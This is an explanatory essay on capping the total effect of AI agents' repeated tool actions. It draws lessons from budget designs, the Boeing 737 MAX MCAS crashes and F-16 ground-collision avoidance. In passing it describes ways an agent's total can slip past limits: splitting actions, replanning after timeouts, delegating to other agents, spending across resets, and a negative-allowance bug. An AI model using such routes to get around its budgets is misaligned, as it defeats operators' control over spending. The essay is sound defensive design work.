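# Limiting the Total Effect of Repeated Actions by AI Agents

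## Why approving each action does not limit the total

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can issue payments, write to databases, send email or start servers in a cloud account. It does this by tool calling, which *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines as generating a structured request to run a named function with specific parameters, for example a refund function with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software then carries out the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), points out that the user typically states a goal and leaves the agent to choose the steps as it gathers information. Nobody therefore knows in advance how many actions the agent will take in a run, which is one continuous episode of its work from instruction to stop.

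An agent's authority is how much it is able and permitted to change, regardless of its intentions. Most work on controlling that authority concerns which actions the agent may take. A system can judge each action correctly and still not limit their total effect.

### Permission, one call at a time

Microsoft's guidance of July 2026 is typical of current practice. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, narrow roles and a list of approved tools. Every service that receives a call should check the agent's role and scope again, and high-impact operations such as deletions and exports should need an extra approval. Microsoft warns that several reasonable roles can combine to allow a dangerous chain of actions. It recommends analysing the permissions together, but this analysis does not count the actions the agent has already taken.

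Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, goes further by also tracking which sensitive resources a task has touched. The harness, the software that relays an agent's tool calls, keeps this record and refuses any call that the task's policy does not name. Once an agent has read protected data, for instance, the harness may block outside destinations until someone authorizes a new task. This helps against leaks, but the harness records what the agent touched and not how much it did, so the record need not be any different after a thousand refunds than after one.

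Suppose a retailer lets a support agent refund up to $50 per call, at most twenty times an hour. Every refund passes both checks. The agent can pay out $1,000 an hour, $24,000 a day and $720,000 in thirty days without breaking a rule. In general, a limit of c per action and r actions per unit of time permits a total of

c · r · T

over a time T, and this grows without end as T grows. Tightening the numbers only changes the slope. With a $25 cap the agent needs two days to pay out $24,000 instead of one.

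Something similar already happens with what agents spend on their own computing. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns from 21 projects that provide software for running agents. In a typical retry loop, each attempt costs a few cents, but the total can reach thousands of dollars before an operator notices. The cases come from public bug reports, so they show that the failure recurs across independent projects but can't be used to estimate reliably how often it happens.

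One safeguard is to have a person approve each action. The payments company Stripe started this way, according to its *Giving agents the ability to pay*: at launch, a person had to review every spending request from an agent, with spending limits to come later. But a reviewer can judge only what the prompt shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, and the violation came earlier, when the agent copied the raw rows.

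In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on such requests. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe ones. Adding the exact parameters of the call reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction with a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. With a display that stated the combined consequence, they approved 24%, though the improvement over the plain log was small enough to be chance. These violations concerned where data came from, not sums of money, so the percentages do not carry over directly to refunds. But people approving refunds face the same difficulty, because a prompt to approve a $50 refund looks the same whether it is the first of the day or the four-hundredth.

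### Three kinds of limit

A per-action limit restricts the size or kind of each action, such as a maximum of $50 per refund. A rate limit caps the number of actions, or their total effect, in a given period, such as twenty refunds an hour. A cumulative limit caps the total effect of all actions since a stated starting point, such as $5,000 since the agent's owner last reviewed its work.

Only a cumulative limit requires a running total, the stored sum of effects so far. Each action adds a charge to this total. The budget is the amount the total may reach before the system refuses further actions or refers them to a person. A budget limits how much otherwise admissible work may run but does not authorize that work (*Agent libOS*, 2026), so actions still need permission.

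One settings menu can include all three kinds of limit. Stripe offers limits on its payment cards per authorization, per day, per week, per month and for all time. The daily limit is cumulative within a day, but over a year it works as a rate limit because the count resets every day. Only the all-time limit caps the total that can ever be spent on a card.

A limit on each increment does not limit the position, which is the net result of all the increments so far. The flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the tail surface by a bounded amount per command, but it could then issue the command again. For an agent that manages servers, an increment limit might be "start at most two at a time" and a position limit "never have more than ten running". Position can also fall. An agent that starts ten servers and shuts down eight has taken eighteen actions but has a position of two, and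 the limit should apply to the position if the danger lies in the number running. Nobody can fully undo the effect of an irreversible action, so a sent payment, for example, stays in the total permanently.

### Budgets that refill

Most budgets replenish, because few operators want one that runs out permanently. The standard design comes from computer networking. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a notional bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate and discards any overflow. An action of size S may proceed only if the bucket holds at least S tokens, and the action then removes S tokens from the bucket.

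The bound on the total follows in two steps. Call the bucket's capacity B and its refill rate ρ. At the start of any interval of length T the bucket holds at most B, and during the interval at most ρT more flows in. Since every action must pay from one or the other, the total cannot exceed

B + ρT.

If the refund agent has a budget that holds at most $500 and refills at $100 an hour, it can pay out at most $2,900 in its first day, compared with $24,000 before. Over thirty days it can pay out $72,500. The capacity B limits how much the agent can pay out at once, and the refill rate ρ determines how fast the total can grow over the long run. A refilling budget is therefore still a rate limit, though one that allows bursts, and it limits the cumulative total only when ρ is zero.

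Many systems use a cruder rule and reset the count to zero at fixed times. If the budget is B per day and the reset comes at midnight, an agent can spend B at 23:59 and B again at 00:01, which is twice the daily budget in two minutes. The same problem occurs with a period of any length. Appwrite, a maker of developer tools, gives the example of a limit of 100 requests per minute, which lets 200 through within a couple of seconds around the reset. It adds that the reset unblocks every client at once, so automatic retries pile up right afterward.

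The usual fix is a sliding window. Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes using the previous period's count to estimate the current rate, instead of completely resetting the counter each period. Ten seconds into a one-minute window, for example, five sixths of the previous minute's count would still apply. This mostly prevents an agent from using two periods' limits in quick succession around a reset, but it does not prevent the slow growth over weeks.

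A quota over a long window still allows bursts. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026) describe this problem in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, a draft internet standard. A quota of 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds averages ten units a second, but a client may use nearly all of it in a far shorter time. They advise adding a short window to the long one. In one of their examples, a server grants 1,000 units an hour and 5,000 a day, because the hourly quota alone would permit 24,000 a day and the daily quota alone would permit 5,000 in a minute. Mohammadi (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents in *The Irreversibility Budget*, using short windows to limit bursts and longer ones to limit campaigns. In a simulated attack spread over three windows, a budget that reset with each window let 72% of the campaign through.

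### How a total escapes the check

Scheduled resets are visible in the settings, but a count may also return to zero because a process restarts, a new run begins or somebody issues a new credential. The agent then gets a new budget that no one decided to grant, whether it waited for the reset or encountered it by chance.

An agent can get around a per-action limit by splitting an action into smaller ones. Under a $50 cap on each refund, it cannot issue a single refund of $200 but can issue four of $50. This can happen without bad intent. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent whose request times out may make a new plan, which may split the request, change its arguments or use a different tool. Services often detect duplicates by an identifier that stays the same across attempts, but the replanned request no longer carries it. If the original request was a purchase that went through despite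 the timeout, the agent has now bought twice.

Sharing the work among several agents has the same effect. In an example from the same survey, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent delegates to two others that may each buy one item. Both stay within their limit, but the user ends up with two items. In general, N agents, each limited by a token bucket with capacity B and rate ρ, can together reach NB + NρT over a time T. Ten refund agents with the bucket above could pay out $5,000 at once and $1,000 an hour after that.

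A single shared budget can limit the total only if it works when several agents use it at once. Otherwise, two agents can each read that $50 remains and each send a $50 refund. Khan found this kind of race in 11 of the catalogued cases and reproduced it. An unprotected shared counter overspent in all 30 trials, while a properly locked one overspent in none. Another approach is to divide the budget when one agent delegates work to another. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's, so that the two cannot spend the same money. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, however, so giving a child a negative allowance increased the parent's budget.

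Finally, a limit can fail because it counts the wrong unit. The limit of twenty refunds an hour counts calls rather than the dollars the retailer loses. The draft standard by Polli and colleagues defines three units (requests, bytes of content and simultaneous requests), none of which measures harm. Concordat's software automatically counts tool calls and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), but it has no model prices, so the application must supply any charge in dollars. Choosing a unit is even harder when actions have different kinds of effects. Mohammadi notes that a count of actions treats a cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract as equal.

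### Five questions to ask of a limit

Aircraft, insulin pumps, trading systems and AI agents have little in common as machines, but the same questions apply to the limits on each.

1. What does the limit count? It may be actions, money, degrees of movement or expected loss, and it may be the size of each step or the position reached.

2. Who keeps the count? An agent's own account of its spending is weak evidence, because text that misleads the agent can distort the account as well. The scope of the count belongs here too. One total per agent permits more than one total per principal, the person, workflow or organisation on whose account the agents act.

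3. When does the check happen? An alert after the fact cannot recall a payment. *Agent libOS* separates two kinds of advance check: a preflight check rejects an action that cannot fit but holds nothing back, while a reservation sets aside the maximum cost before the action starts and corrects the figure afterwards. If the outcome stays unclear, the system charges the maximum. Reserving ties up money, and Khan's default method set aside four to six times what the calls turned out to cost.

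4. What resets the count? Candidates include the clock, a restart, a new run and a person's decision.

5. What happens at the limit? In networking, the textbook options are to delay the excess, drop it or mark it for worse treatment. One company's spending rules, in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), send the user a warning at 90% of a monthly allowance and block at 100%. Refusal is enough for refunds. A system that must keep running, such as an aircraft in flight, needs a fallback, a simpler and trusted behaviour that takes over.

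Stripe's cards are a good first trial because Stripe now offers them for agents. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes a limit on the amount spent in the card's currency, which can be set by type of merchant. Stripe keeps the count, so an agent can't change it unless it has the key for changing the settings. A cardholder's limit covers all of that person's cards, so several agents can share one limit. Stripe checks the limit before each purchase, but the total it uses may be up to 30 seconds out of date, so purchases in quick succession could together exceed the limit.

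Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes the spending limit's period as rolling, but according to the reference page, all date-based intervals start at midnight UTC. If the reference page is right, an agent with the default limit of $500 a day can spend about $1,000 in the minutes around midnight. Replacing the card does not reset the count. Stripe declines purchases at the limit, but merchants can still post tips and fees afterwards, which may carry the total past it.

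## The Boeing 737 MAX: repeated trim commands and the limit added afterwards

The count on a Stripe card resets once a day, but the allowance in the Boeing 737 MAX's original flight-control software reset every time a pilot corrected the software's last command, which could happen several times a minute. Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading activated the software, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

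The US aviation regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the software before and after its redesign. The details of the first accident come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT.

### The tail and the software that moved it

Two surfaces at the tail control an airliner's pitch, the angle of its nose. The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the back. On the 737 the whole stabilizer pivots through about 17 degrees, and its position determines the pitch the aircraft will hold when the pilot applies no force to the controls. Setting that position is called trimming. The elevator, a movable flap along the stabilizer's rear edge, makes quicker corrections when the pilot pushes or pulls the control column. If the stabilizer is in the wrong position, the pilot has to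 keep pushing or pulling the column to counteract it. If it is far enough out of position, the elevator can no longer fully counteract it.

Pilots normally trim with a switch on the control wheel, which runs an electric motor. They can also cut power to the motor with two cutout switches and turn the stabilizer by hand, using a wheel beside their seats. The trim indicator shows trim in units of one degree. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim, and zero is the nose-down stop.

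The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. A vane on each side of the forward fuselage measures it.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down in those conditions to make the column feel heavier. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps up, and only at angles of attack that an airliner doesn't normally reach. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA accepted this.

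On a 737, pulling back on the column normally interrupts any electric nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was running.

### The original logic

KNKT and the FAA describe the same sequence:

1. The flight control computer in charge of that flight read one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. When the reading passed a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS started.
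2. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed it could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. At high speed, where the same movement has more effect, the maximum was 0.65 degrees.
3. If the angle of attack then fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabilizer back and reset.
4. If the pilot used the trim switch, MCAS stopped immediately. It reset when the pilot released the switch.
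5. Five seconds after that reset, if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS issued a new command.

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each command separately. Each command moved the stabilizer by an increment whose size did not depend on the stabilizer's current position, and the software did not keep a running total of these increments.

Boeing had first set the limit at 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. KNKT points out that two commands without correction were then enough to reach the maximum nose-down position.

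The reset in step 4 was based on the assumption that the pilot would use the switch to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. In that case, a new command would start from the same trim position as the last one.

### How partial corrections add up

Suppose the aircraft is flying level at low speed with the trim at 5.5 units, and a faulty sensor triggers MCAS. The first command moves the trim to 3.0. The pilot holds the switch until the trim returns to 4.5, then releases it. Five seconds later, a second command moves the trim to 2.0. The pilot brings it back to 3.5, and a third command moves it to 1.0. On Lion Air 610, the rapid descent began when the trim was at about 1.5.

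In general, if each command moves the stabilizer by m and the pilot undoes u of it each time, then just after the nth command the stabilizer is

n · m − (n − 1) · u

away from where it began. With the numbers above, that is 2.5 degrees after the first command, 3.5 after the second and 4.5 after the third. The error stays at 2.5 only if u equals m, meaning that the pilot undoes every command in full.

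Based on the trim positions and timings in KNKT's report, the pilots' switch moves the stabilizer at about 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up, compared with 0.27 for MCAS. A pilot would therefore need to hold the switch for more than twelve seconds to undo a nine-second MCAS command. In the example, the third command ends less than a minute after the first began.

The pilot in the example would have done better never to touch the trim switch. The trim would have stayed at 3.0 because nothing would have reset MCAS. KNKT lists leaving the switch alone as one of three ways to escape the situation, along with correcting fully each time and using the cutout switches. But a pilot who did not know that MCAS existed had no reason to suspect that a short press on the trim switch would trigger another command.

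In December 2018 investigators tested the accident conditions in Boeing's engineering simulator. When they countered MCAS with short presses of the trim switch, the trim error accumulated until pulling on the column could no longer hold altitude. They also let MCAS activate without trimming against it. Holding the column took significant force after one activation, and after two full activations a participant called it "too heavy".

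### Three flights

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started just after takeoff and ran until landing about 96 minutes later.

The captain handed control to the first officer, whose instruments were working. After the flaps came up, MCAS began trimming nose-down. A third pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. KNKT reports that MCAS had by then activated 12 times over about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. When the captain restored power a few minutes later, the nose-down trimming resumed almost at once, so he cut the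 power again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. He later reported the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches.

The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS first activated about two minutes after takeoff, when the crew retracted the flaps, and ran for about ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for nearly three minutes, and then retracted them a second time. The remaining six and a half minutes of the flight recording contain at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots.

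The captain was flying for the first 21 of these commands. By KNKT's timings, they lasted about 96 seconds in total, which at 0.27 degrees per second comes to about 26 degrees of nose-down movement, more than the stabilizer's entire range of 17 degrees. The captain reversed almost all of this movement, usually bringing the trim back above 5 units, and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning the constant trimming. The first officer had been busy looking for and reading checklists. The table shows the trim from just after the handover, when it was at 5.4 units.

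| Seconds after 6:31 a.m. | Automatic nose-down trim | Trim recorded | Pull on the column | First officer's nose-up trim before the next command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 s | 3.4 | – | 1 s |
| 15 | 3 s | 2.9 | 65 lb | 5 s in two presses |
| 27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 82 lb | 2 s |
| 43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 93 lb | 2 s |
| 53 | until the recording ended | – | – | – |

None of these commands exceeded 2.5 degrees. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds of pull for a short period with both hands, and the first officer was pulling harder than that by the third command.

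Fewer commands were enough on the Ethiopian flight. According to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the left sensor showed 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3 shortly after takeoff. After the autopilot disengaged, the recorder registered four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabilizer. Meanwhile, the crew countered with the electric trim and used the cutout switches, as the procedure required, but reported that trimming by hand was not working. The switches stop further movement but leave the stabilizer where it is, so they help only if the crew can still move it back by other means.

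### Why Boeing judged many activations no worse than one

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activations during development and, according to KNKT, deemed them no worse than a single one. They assumed that the flight crew would trim out each command. In the formula above, this means setting u equal to m, so the error never exceeds one command, however many there are. The safety analysis in effect relied on crews to keep the total at zero, although Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

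Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that a crew would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds, but this assumption matched the pilots' behaviour poorly. On flight 610 the captain pulled the column back within two seconds of the first activation, but he did not use the trim switch until MCAS had run for ten seconds. At the second activation he took eight seconds to use it. KNKT found the delay understandable because the pilots were reacting to the force on the column, and their first response was to pull.

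Boeing's simulator tests could not have revealed the problem either. They covered a false activation up to the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees, but not up to the low-speed limit of 2.5 degrees. Boeing produced the false movement directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not also have to deal with a stick shaker or conflicting airspeeds.

The judgement affected the rest of the design. Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as "major", meaning a significant loss of safety margin, which is one category below "hazardous". A major failure may have a probability of up to one in 100,000, while a hazardous one must stay below one in ten million. KNKT says that meeting the stricter limit generally requires measurements from two sensors. Because of the major rating, Boeing also did not have to do the detailed fault analysis that might have shown how much depended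 on one sensor.

### The redesigned limits

Boeing changed three things about when and how far MCAS can move the stabilizer.

The first change makes the software compare readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and disable MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time.

The second is a cumulative limit. MCAS may activate only once per high-angle event, which begins when the measured angle rises above the threshold with the flaps up and the aircraft in manual flight. MCAS pauses if the pilot uses the trim switch. It may resume afterwards if the angle is still high and increasing, but only to complete the original command. The FAA gives the maximum for each event as "a cumulative total of one MCAS delta stabilizer table value", which is one command of at most 2.5 degrees, and less at higher speeds.

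The limit therefore counts the nose-down movement that MCAS commands and allows a total of one command's worth. The pilot's corrections neither reset nor reduce the running total, which resets only when the measured angle of attack falls well below the threshold. In the earlier example, the pilot's partial correction would leave the trim at 4.5, and MCAS could not command any more nose-down movement.

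A limit on the trim applied per event does not limit the number of events. A faulty reading that swung above and below the threshold would start a new event each time it rose. MCAS is supposed to remove its own nose-down trim when the reading falls, but if it did not remove all of it, the remaining trim could add up across events.

The third change covers this case. The software records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates and compares the current position with it. If the difference reaches a set value, the software disables MCAS and the related speed trim function for the rest of the flight. Boeing set the value so that the pilots can still hold level flight with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches. The FAA calls this the maximum command limit and does not expect it to take effect, given the other changes.

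This limit applies to position, so it also works differently from the limit per event. While the captain of flight 610 was countering MCAS, the trim stayed within about two and a half degrees of where it had been at the first activation. A position limit alone would probably have allowed all 21 of those commands, because it has to allow one legitimate command of that size. The limit per event would have ended the sequence at the third command. After the captain handed over control, the trim moved far from its starting point, and the position limit would have taken effect as well.

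The software sets a new starting position after one uninterrupted minute with the autopilot engaged or five uninterrupted minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold, whichever comes first. These conditions are safer than the original one, which was the pilot releasing the trim switch. Pilots did that most often when MCAS was malfunctioning, so the fault itself kept causing resets, and a release did not show that the aircraft was back in trim. MCAS works only in manual flight above the threshold, so it is inactive throughout either of the new waiting periods. In that time, any nose-down movement left over from a malfunction would be hard for a crew to overlook.

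Flight 610 would not have met either condition. The crew never engaged the autopilot, and after the second flap retraction the pauses between automatic commands lasted less than twenty seconds. The starting position from the first activation would have stayed in use until the end of the flight.

When the software disables MCAS, the pilots fly manually as normal. A light comes on, but the crew does not need to respond to it. The aircraft loses the heavier column feel near a stall, which matters for certification but rarely in service, so switching MCAS off has little downside. The software needs to do this while the pilots can still control the aircraft by hand.

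### The sensor, the repair and the crew

Many people would emphasize the sensor problem more than the repeated commands, because a false reading triggered them and MCAS relied on one sensor when the aircraft had two. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, told the Los Angeles Times that the Indonesian findings confirmed "Boeing's failure to ensure a safe design" and the FAA's inadequate oversight (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

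This view is hard to dispute where it concerns the sensors. Their readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, far more than the 5.5 degrees the software now accepts. Comparing them would have kept MCAS from activating repeatedly on either flight, even without a cumulative limit.

False readings of this kind had happened before. Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker activated, and KNKT notes that angle-of-attack failures caused most of the activations on 737s. Of the 30 crews, 21 turned back, three diverted, five continued to their destination, and one crew's decision is unknown. Only one of these aircraft was a 737 MAX, the one that Lion Air flew from Denpasar. Crews on the older models faced alarming and contradictory instruments, but they had no MCAS moving the stabilizer. Boeing's choice of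 a single sensor was also partly a result of its mistake about repetition. If Boeing had recognized how severe repeated MCAS activations could be, the stricter rating would have led it to use both sensors.

Maintenance also failed at several points. An American repair shop probably introduced the 21-degree error by leaving a switch on its test equipment in the wrong position. The installation test in Denpasar should have caught it, but the engineer did not record the values, and the photographs he offered as evidence showed a different aircraft. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* describes an advance copy of the report, which found that Lion Air should have grounded the jet after the earlier faults and that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs. Better maintenance would very likely have saved flight 610,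 but it is less useful as a general protection because vanes also fail in service, for example when a bird hits one.

The argument about the crew relies mostly on the flight from Denpasar, from which the FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the failure and deal with it using existing procedures. One successful crew is weak evidence for this, particularly as it had a third pilot in the cockpit and still needed 12 activations to find the answer. The captain of flight 610 countered 21 commands in a row and lost control of the situation only by handing over to the first officer without an explanation. KNKT criticizes the pilots' coordination, and the first officer's training records show difficulty with aircraft handling. But a design that is safe only if pilots fully counter every command has very little tolerance for such weaknesses.

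On flight 610, the first two commands after the final flap retraction lasted two and six seconds and moved the stabilizer about 2.2 degrees. Even without the sensor comparison, the cumulative limit would have stopped the third command after roughly one more second and prevented the other 23 for as long as the false reading stayed high. The crew would then have had one command's worth of trim to reverse, at their own pace. The limit would probably have saved the Ethiopian flight too, though this is less certain without a full record of its trim positions.

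The limit would not have prevented the false activation, and the pilots would still have had to pull hard against one command until they trimmed it out. It also would not have stopped the stick shaker or fixed the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that occupied both Lion Air crews. The limit applies only to MCAS, so it does not protect against a fault elsewhere in a flight control computer that moves the stabilizer. Boeing added a separate monitor for such faults, in which each of the two computers checks the other's trim commands.

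The limit matters most when the software cannot compare the two sensors. If it detects an electrical failure in one sensor, it stops using that sensor, and MCAS continues with the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one occurred, a false reading from the remaining sensor could still trigger MCAS, but only for one command.

Boeing said that the changes would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again. A panel of experts who had not worked on the original certification also reviewed the changes. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) found the redesign compliant and safe. The panel also asked for an evaluation of how much strength pilots need to turn the trim wheel by hand, and accepted Boeing's finding that they do not need exceptional strength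 within the aircraft's certified limits. The Ethiopian crew had resorted to that wheel after MCAS had already moved the stabilizer nose-down. With the new limits, a crew should be able to hold the aircraft level before using the wheel.

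## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16: a fallback that takes over in time

If an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, software takes the controls from the pilot, pulls up and then gives them back. This is the reverse of the fallback on the redesigned 737 MAX, where the software disables MCAS at its limit and the pilots carry on by hand.

Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16 is an example of runtime assurance, a design in which a trusted monitor watches an unverified controller during operation and switches to a fallback in time to keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) counts human operators as unverified controllers too. A fighter pilot, for example, can lose consciousness in a hard turn.

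### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". An advanced controller runs the machine most of the time but is too complex to verify. A simpler controller, which engineers have verified, performs less well. A decision module selects which of the two is in control. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, describes the result as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

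*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but could not verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then quickly check that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always sorted correctly.

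Physical machines are harder because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still stabilize the machine after the command, which is easier to determine. If it might not be able to, the decision module rejects the command. Otherwise, the module allows the command, even if it is a poor one.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary software used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of flight conditions that the secondary software can handle.

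Engineers then have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers have assumed. They don't have to verify the complex part, so its developers can update it without repeating the safety verification.

### When to switch

A state can be acceptable now and still lead inevitably to an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system out of harm from that point on. The monitor has to keep the system within the recoverable states, which are usually far fewer than the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

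The monitor checks at intervals, and between two checks the main controller can do anything the machine physically permits. This leads to the following rule:

*Let the main controller continue for another step only if every state it could reach during that step is recoverable. Otherwise, switch to the fallback now.*

For the proof, suppose the state is recoverable at one check. If the rule lets the main controller continue, the state will still be recoverable at the next check, and the same argument applies there. If the rule calls for a switch, the fallback starts from a recoverable state, so it succeeds by definition. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore never comes to harm. The proof assumes nothing about the main controller's intentions or quality.

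A car approaching a wall at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with brakes that can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 30² / (2 · 6) = 75 metres to stop. The monitor checks every half second, and between checks the main controller could accelerate the car by up to 2 metres per second every second. In the worst case, the car travels 15.25 metres before the next check and reaches 31 metres per second, at which speed it needs 80.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore brake if the wall is less than about 95.4 metres away.

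A monitor that waits until the wall is 75 metres away will brake too late. If the wall is 76 metres away at one check, the monitor does nothing. Half a second later the wall is 60.75 metres away, but the car needs 80.1 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 55 km/h despite full braking.

Switching too early is also a problem. Engineers can usually only estimate the set of recoverable states, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The system is unsafe if the estimate is too large, but if it is too small, the decision module switches when it doesn't need to and wastes the advanced controller's abilities. Jäger and colleagues reduce this waste by computing most of the estimate in advance and giving the system several fallback controllers, which can recover from different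 states. On their robot, the decision module needed 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

The decision module also needs a rule for when to switch back. If it returned control right at the boundary of the recoverable region, the next command could trigger another switch, so it makes sense to wait until the system is well inside that region.

### How the F-16 system decides

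Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force's research laboratory and NASA developed the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by NASA's project manager, describes how it works:

1. The software takes the aircraft's position and motion from its navigation equipment and looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored digital map. It reduces the terrain to a profile by taking the highest point in each band of distance.
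2. It predicts the path of a recovery. The prediction begins with a short delay, followed by a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. It takes the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust into account.
3. It compares this path with the terrain profile, allowing for errors in both.
4. At the last moment at which the recovery would still clear the terrain, it commands the recovery, and an autopilot flies it.

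The software tests the recovery path against the terrain rather than the aircraft's current path, so a pilot may fly straight at a mountain for as long as pulling up would still work. This is the test for a recoverable state, and the delay at the start of the prediction corresponds to the step between checks. For that delay, the software appears to extrapolate the aircraft's present motion instead of assuming the worst manoeuvre the pilot could attempt. That is less strict than the rule derived above, but a system that followed the rule strictly would take over during much of the low flying that fighter pilots do on purpose.

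The engineers measured the margin in seconds instead of feet. A height of 3,000 feet is ample in a shallow descent but may be too little in a steep, fast dive, whereas two seconds until recovery becomes impossible is the same margin in both. The test crews flew their first runs with a margin of at least four seconds, then reduced it to three, then two, and finally to a minimum of 1.5.

According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, a 2016 Air Force magazine article, the system first prompts the pilot to act and takes over only if the pilot does nothing. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. It takes over late enough that a conscious pilot who was aware of the situation would already have reacted, according to Aviation Today (2018). The pilot can also override the system.

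The designers ranked their requirements, and preventing collisions came last:

1. Do no harm. The system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. It may act only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without a takeover.
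3. Prevent collisions.

This order makes sense because the system has full control of the aircraft for a few seconds, so a false takeover at low altitude or in formation could itself kill someone. Pilots would also have good reason to switch off a system that often took control unnecessarily. The second requirement remains a research problem. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) argue that earlier work neglected it and propose a design that adapts its safety condition to the state of the flight.

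### The record in service

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro estimates that the student had been less than four seconds from death.

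The cockpit issued warnings during the student's flight, but warnings alone were not enough because the student had blacked out and could not respond. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives the average length of such a blackout as 12 seconds, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery.

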